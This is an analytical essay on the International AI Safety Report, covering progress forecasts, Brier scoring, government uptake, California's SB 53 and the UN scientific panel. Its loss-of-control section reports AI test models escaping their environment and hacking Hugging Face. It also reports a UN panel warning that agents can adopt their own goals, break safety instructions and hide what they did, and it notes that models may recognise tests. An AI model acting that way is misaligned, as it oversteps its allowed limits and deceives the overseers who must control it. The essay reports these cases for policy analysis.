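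METR looked at one company and one kind of task, whereas the forecast covers AI progress in general. The starting points also differ, which could work in the forecast's favour. If task lengths grew threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year afterwards, the pace had already about doubled before METR's comparison begins. A second doubling would make progress about four times as fast as before 2024, which is more than the forecast requires. This rough calculation combines two different measures, and progress on well-specified tasks may be a poor guide to the rest of AI research. Still, an acceleration that both groups of forecasters thought unlikely now looks considerably more plausible.

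A small experiment points the same way. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used only one task, and because it compared two AI models, it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

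When Bengio and colleagues reviewed this subject in February, the evidence was mixed and included a study in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19%. They described the understanding of feedback loops as minimal, which was fair. The evidence has since improved, but a review of published research can't use much of it because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

### Loss of control

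Bengio's 2025 report describes a "broad consensus" that AI at the time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* that in July 2026, AI models OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The UN scientific panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September. In the UN's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together outside a laboratory. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly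 break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

The panel did not predict severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. It defined loss of control more broadly than the report does, as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The report's narrower definition excludes incidents that people managed to stop.

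The 2025 statement still holds, because it was about the systems of 2024 and nothing that happened in 2026 shows that those systems were more dangerous than the experts thought. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so its brief is not an independent check on his earlier work.

A related statement from February 2026 became outdated much faster. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* quotes the 2026 report as saying that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. About five months later, AI models broke into a real company by themselves. One successful attack does not prove reliability, so the sentence may still be literally true, but a government could have taken it as reassurance for only those five months.

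Developers may be able to train this behaviour away, as some sceptics expect. In a test OpenAI based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. However, the 2026 report warns that models can recognise tests, and GPT-6 Astra may have recognised this one.

### The range that nobody can score

Forecasters often judge probabilities with a Brier score. For each possible outcome, they take the probability someone gave it, subtract 1 if the outcome occurred or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the sum of these squares, and a lower score is better.

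Suppose the 2025 report had given slow progress a 20% chance, rapid progress 50% and extremely rapid progress 30%. If progress then turned out to be rapid, the report's score would be 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.38, which is better than the 0.67 scored by someone with no opinion who gave each outcome a third. If progress had been extremely rapid instead, the report would have scored 0.78, which is worse than the person with no opinion.

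These weights are invented, because the report contains none. The report also doesn't define its speeds of progress, so there is no agreed outcome to score. Both gaps make it easy to claim success afterwards. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that developments had "largely remained consistent with the rapid AI progress trajectories" in the 2025 report. That is true, but slow progress would have been just as consistent with the 2025 report.

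The range is defensible because a government deciding whether to prepare for something may care less about the most likely outcome than about whether it can safely ignore the extreme ones. If the report had predicted only rapid progress, many readers would have forgotten the 30% chance of something faster, which carries much of the danger. Bengio and colleagues argue similarly in the 2026 report that policymakers need plans for several scenarios, because they can underestimate capabilities that are arriving quickly or overreact to advances that never become useful.

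But this is a reason to publish the whole range, and adding weights would not remove any of it. The next edition could weight the OECD scenarios, which are specific enough to score, unlike the three speeds.

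## How have governments and critics received it?

Governments have praised every edition, but there is little evidence that the report has changed what they do. The clearest example of its influence is in California, where an expert group built on the 2025 report and legislators then acted on the group's advice. The United States had a nominee on the first two panels but dropped out before the 2026 report appeared. The most detailed criticism concerns what the report leaves out and who takes part.

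### Forewords and summits

The ministers' forewords have gradually put less emphasis on safety and more on opportunity and access. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, called Bengio's interim report a "landmark", and South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, hoped it would lead to safeguards that suited both developed and developing countries. In the 2025 report, the French minister Clara Chappaz and Donelan's successor, Peter Kyle, described AI as "the defining opportunity of our generation" and presented safety as the way to get people to adopt AI. In 2026, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that fair access to data and computing power was also essential.

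The first full report, published in 2025, reached governments just as many of them were losing interest in AI safety. The UK had published the interim report for discussion at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where governments reaffirmed their commitments to AI safety. The 2025 report came out 12 days before the Paris summit, whose closing statement dealt mainly with inclusivity and sustainability, according to the House of Lords Library. Neither the UK, which had commissioned the report, nor the United States signed that statement. The US vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The newsletter article *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* calls Paris a major shift in global AI policy, with even the EU retreating from its strictest proposals.

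The British minister Kanishka Narayan promised only that the organisers would showcase the new report at the Delhi summit in February 2026. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the launch, said the findings were expected to "inform discussions" there. No government has to respond to the report at a summit, so a minister can welcome it without discussing its findings.

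### How the United States left

The 2026 report lists 29 nominating countries, all those in the 2025 report except the United States. At the launch, Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department, which had supplied the US nominee, did not respond to a request for comment.

The decision probably came late. Bengio's Second Key Update, published on 25 November 2025, still listed 30 countries on the panel ten weeks before the 2026 report came out. A late decision fits Bengio's account, since the panel would have seen drafts by then.

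The US more likely objected to the whole project than to the report's content, but without an official explanation, nobody outside the government can be sure. In September 2025, the US strongly opposed all multilateral AI governance initiatives at a UN Security Council debate, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. That month, Axios (2025) reported that no US officials spoke at an AI safety event during the UN General Assembly, although people from the Chinese and Canadian safety institutes were on its panels. The US also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

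It isn't obvious what the US declined to sign, because governments do not approve the report. The press release describes it as "backed by" a panel of nominees, and Bengio and colleagues warn in a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. In practice, a government backs the report by letting its nominee's name appear in it. Even the 2025 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda based on the report, mistakenly describes it as "backed by 33 governments", a figure that includes the UN, the EU and the OECD.

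The wording of the 2026 report also makes the loss easy to miss. The 2025 report referred to 30 countries and named the three organisations separately. The 2026 report refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is still true with 29 countries because the phrase combines countries and organisations.

The US withdrawal probably had little effect on the text, because many of the writers work at American universities and several leading American developers reviewed it. The withdrawal matters more for what happens after publication, since most of the leading developers are American and their own government no longer backs the report's evidence about them.

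### Who has used it

Officials have praised the report generously. When Kyle (2025) sent the 2025 report to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, he wrote that it was "set to become an important resource for policymakers worldwide". By October, Bengio's team was saying on the report's website that it was "already shaping debates and informing evidence-based decisions". The claim about debates is much easier to support than the claim about decisions.

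The best evidence for both comes from California. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, and asked a group of experts for advice. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, wrote that they "build directly upon" the 2025 report. They took their account of AI's capabilities and risks largely from that report and quoted its description of the evidence dilemma. To ease the dilemma, they proposed policies that produce evidence, including public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harm.

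The next bill, SB 53, "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators. The bill requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks, gives all frontier developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers. The California Legislature's *SB 53* credits the expert group with "sound principles", and the Governor of California (2025) cited the group's work when he signed the bill.

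This is the international report's closest connection to a law, but it is indirect. The expert group might well have reached the same recommendations without the report, since California had tried to regulate frontier AI before the 2025 report existed and the group also drew on the history of tobacco, energy and the internet. The two projects also shared people. Rishi Bommasani helped write all three editions of the international report, Scott Singer joined for the third, and Bengio reviewed the Californian draft.

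Slides on the website of the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection use some of the report's material without its caution. They reproduce one of its charts in a passage about superintelligence and extend a METR graph to predict "human level within 5 years", whereas the report took no position on whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid.

In the UK, the House of Lords Library used the 2025 report to brief members for a January 2026 debate on controlling advanced AI. The briefing uses the report's distinction between passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising AI properly, and active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. It also explains that experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk. The report was meant to give non-specialists a fair account of such disputes,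 and this briefing is a good example of that.

But according to the same briefing, the UK has no law specifically about AI. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but no bill had appeared by January 2026. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs in December 2025 that she was thinking about specific areas rather than "a big all-encompassing bill". The UK government pays for much of the report's staff but has been slower to legislate than California.

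The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Bengio chaired one of the working groups that wrote this chapter. Daniel Privitera, lead writer of the first two editions of the report, was a vice-chair, and Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser to all three editions, chaired another group. Their involvement does not show that the report influenced the code, since they could have brought the same ideas to both.

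The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) demands more than the report provides in one respect. It requires companies to estimate when their models will pass the next level of risk, and to state their assumptions. The estimates can be probability distributions, which the report has never given for loss of control.

None of these documents shows a government making a decision because of the report. Such influence is hard to show, since policies usually have several causes and officials may use a report without citing it. Still, after three editions, governments have used it mainly as background reading.

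### The Singapore Consensus

Researchers have used the report more directly. In April 2025, Singapore hosted a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) combined the report's research proposals with those from more than a dozen other sources, adopted the report's definition of general-purpose AI, and drew on its structure.

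The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities sorts safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. It also identifies work that rivals could share without losing an advantage, much as Boeing and Airbus exchange information about aviation safety. For example, AI companies could share methods for testing whether a model is dangerous, because an accident at one company would hurt them all.

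Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the second edition, as an "agenda-focused complement" to the International AI Safety Report. They added a fourth area, society's resilience to AI failures and misuse, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also published a companion report on managing AI agents, with input from leading developers. Contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, so American and Chinese companies were still working together on AI safety months after the US government had left the International AI Safety Report.

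The report's Chair and several of its writers also helped lead the Singapore work, so its agreement with the report is not independent confirmation. The Singapore work turns the report's list of gaps into a research agenda, which funders can use without waiting for governments to agree on regulation.

### The main criticisms

Pouget and colleagues published the fullest critique in August 2024, after a workshop organised by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and the Oxford Martin School. They considered the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and saw its limitations as inevitable compromises in such a new and urgent project.

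One complaint was that the report covered only risks, although many countries and companies care at least as much about benefits. Ireland's nominee had made a similar point about its tone. Bengio answered in the first two editions that the report does not try to assess all of AI's effects, and that people can enjoy the benefits safely only if someone manages the risks. This is reasonable for a safety report, but a minister deciding whether to restrict a model also needs to know what benefits the restriction would give up, and the report does not assess them.

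They also thought the scope was too narrow, even in its coverage of risks. Recommendation algorithms and facial recognition already have large effects on society, but the report leaves them out because they are not general-purpose AI. However, the critics recognised that a broader report would take longer and give governments more to argue about.

The critique describes the participating countries as largely high-income. By the World Bank's classification, 19 of the 30 countries on the 2025 panel were high-income. The other 11, which include China, India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, have roughly four times as many people in total, so the panel is more representative than a count of countries suggests.

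The writers, who have much more influence over the text, are less geographically diverse. Almost all of the 2026 writers who gave an employer worked for organisations in North America or Europe. The clearest exception was Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing. Geographic diversity has improved more among the outside reviewers. The five organisations Bengio thanked for their comments on the interim report were all based in the UK, while the 2026 reviewers included groups from Africa, India and Türkiye.

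Another objection was that the UK had set the procedures alone and given the Chair full editorial control. The best defence of this arrangement is that it saves time. The US departure shows a drawback, which is that a government that dislikes the text can't block it, so its strongest form of protest is to leave. Pouget and colleagues wanted a permanent international home for the report and suggested the OECD, the network of national AI safety institutes or the International Science Council. The UK was still hosting it in 2026.

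The last major criticism was that the report had no way to use proprietary or classified data, or to take in the public's views. Company reviewers have since joined the process, but their comments on a draft are no substitute for test results. Readers also could not check secret evidence. A better solution is to publish more of the evidence, and California's SB 53 may help. From 2027, it requires the state's emergency services office to send legislators an annual anonymized summary of the safety incidents it has reviewed. The report's writers could use these summaries like any other published source.

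Experts also disagree more broadly about whether the most extreme risks deserve so much attention. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has dismissed warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence as "complete B.S." He was criticizing the warnings, not the report, which presents both sides.

### Bengio's advocacy

Bengio is less reserved than the report. At its launch in February 2026, he told the news site Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (*Yoshua Bengio*).

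Bengio went much further in September. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he called for governments to license frontier AI as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, to require liability insurance, and to make developers show independent experts that a system is safe to train and deploy. He described the dangers as "real and imminent", though he acknowledged that the future was uncertain and debated.

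Seven months earlier, he and his co-writers had called the likelihood of loss of control uncertain. New evidence, including the escape of OpenAI's test models in July, could explain much of the difference in tone. The speech did not mention the report, and the ban on policy recommendations applies to the report's own text.

The next edition will probably have to discuss licensing and insurance, and under the current procedures Bengio would have the final say on how it presents the arguments against them. This is another reason to publish the reviewers' comments.

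### The narrower scope and the UN panel

Bengio and colleagues said the 2026 report was narrowed to "emerging risks" because careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and because a narrower report would complement the work of the UN's new scientific panel. They also pointed out that the countries at Bletchley had singled out risks at the frontier of AI.

The choice made the report more speculative. In their summary of the 2025 report, Bommasani and colleagues listed six kinds of harm with clear evidence: scams, non-consensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable outputs and privacy violations. The 2026 report dropped bias and privacy but kept every risk for which they described the evidence as unclear but growing, such as biological attacks and loss of control. The choice is defensible because regulators and researchers already know a good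 deal about bias and privacy. But readers who see only this report could misjudge which harms are best established.

The later report also drops the 2025 report's sections on market concentration and the global divide in AI research, two subjects that matter a great deal to countries without large AI companies. In the foreword, Vaishnaw asks for fair access to computing power and data, but the report no longer has a section on who lacks them.

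The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to cover a broader range of issues. A UN advisory body recommended it in September 2024, and the General Assembly created it in August 2025. It has 40 members from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven areas, including health, education, the economy, human rights, the environment and child safety. It deals with opportunities as well as risks, which addresses one of the main criticisms of the International AI Safety Report.

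Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a problem very similar to the evidence dilemma, which is unsurprising because the same scientist helps lead both projects.

The panel presented its findings to governments in Geneva a few days later. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the United States took part "at the working level". A White House adviser gave a speech about adoption and economic growth, so the US had not completely withdrawn from these discussions.

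Pouget and colleagues had recommended a different division of labour, in which governments would help write the UN's report. They warned that a UN report led only by scientists might weaken the coverage of AI risks without gaining the political legitimacy that government involvement brings. The UN nevertheless chose a panel of independent experts that reports every year, so there are now two such reports.

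The work of the two bodies already overlaps. The UN panel also publishes short briefs on urgent issues, and in September it issued one on the July incident, the kind of emerging risk that the 2026 report had focused on. Bengio's position on both bodies should make it easier to avoid duplicating work, but it also means that governments looking for a second opinion on his report will not get a fully independent one from the UN.
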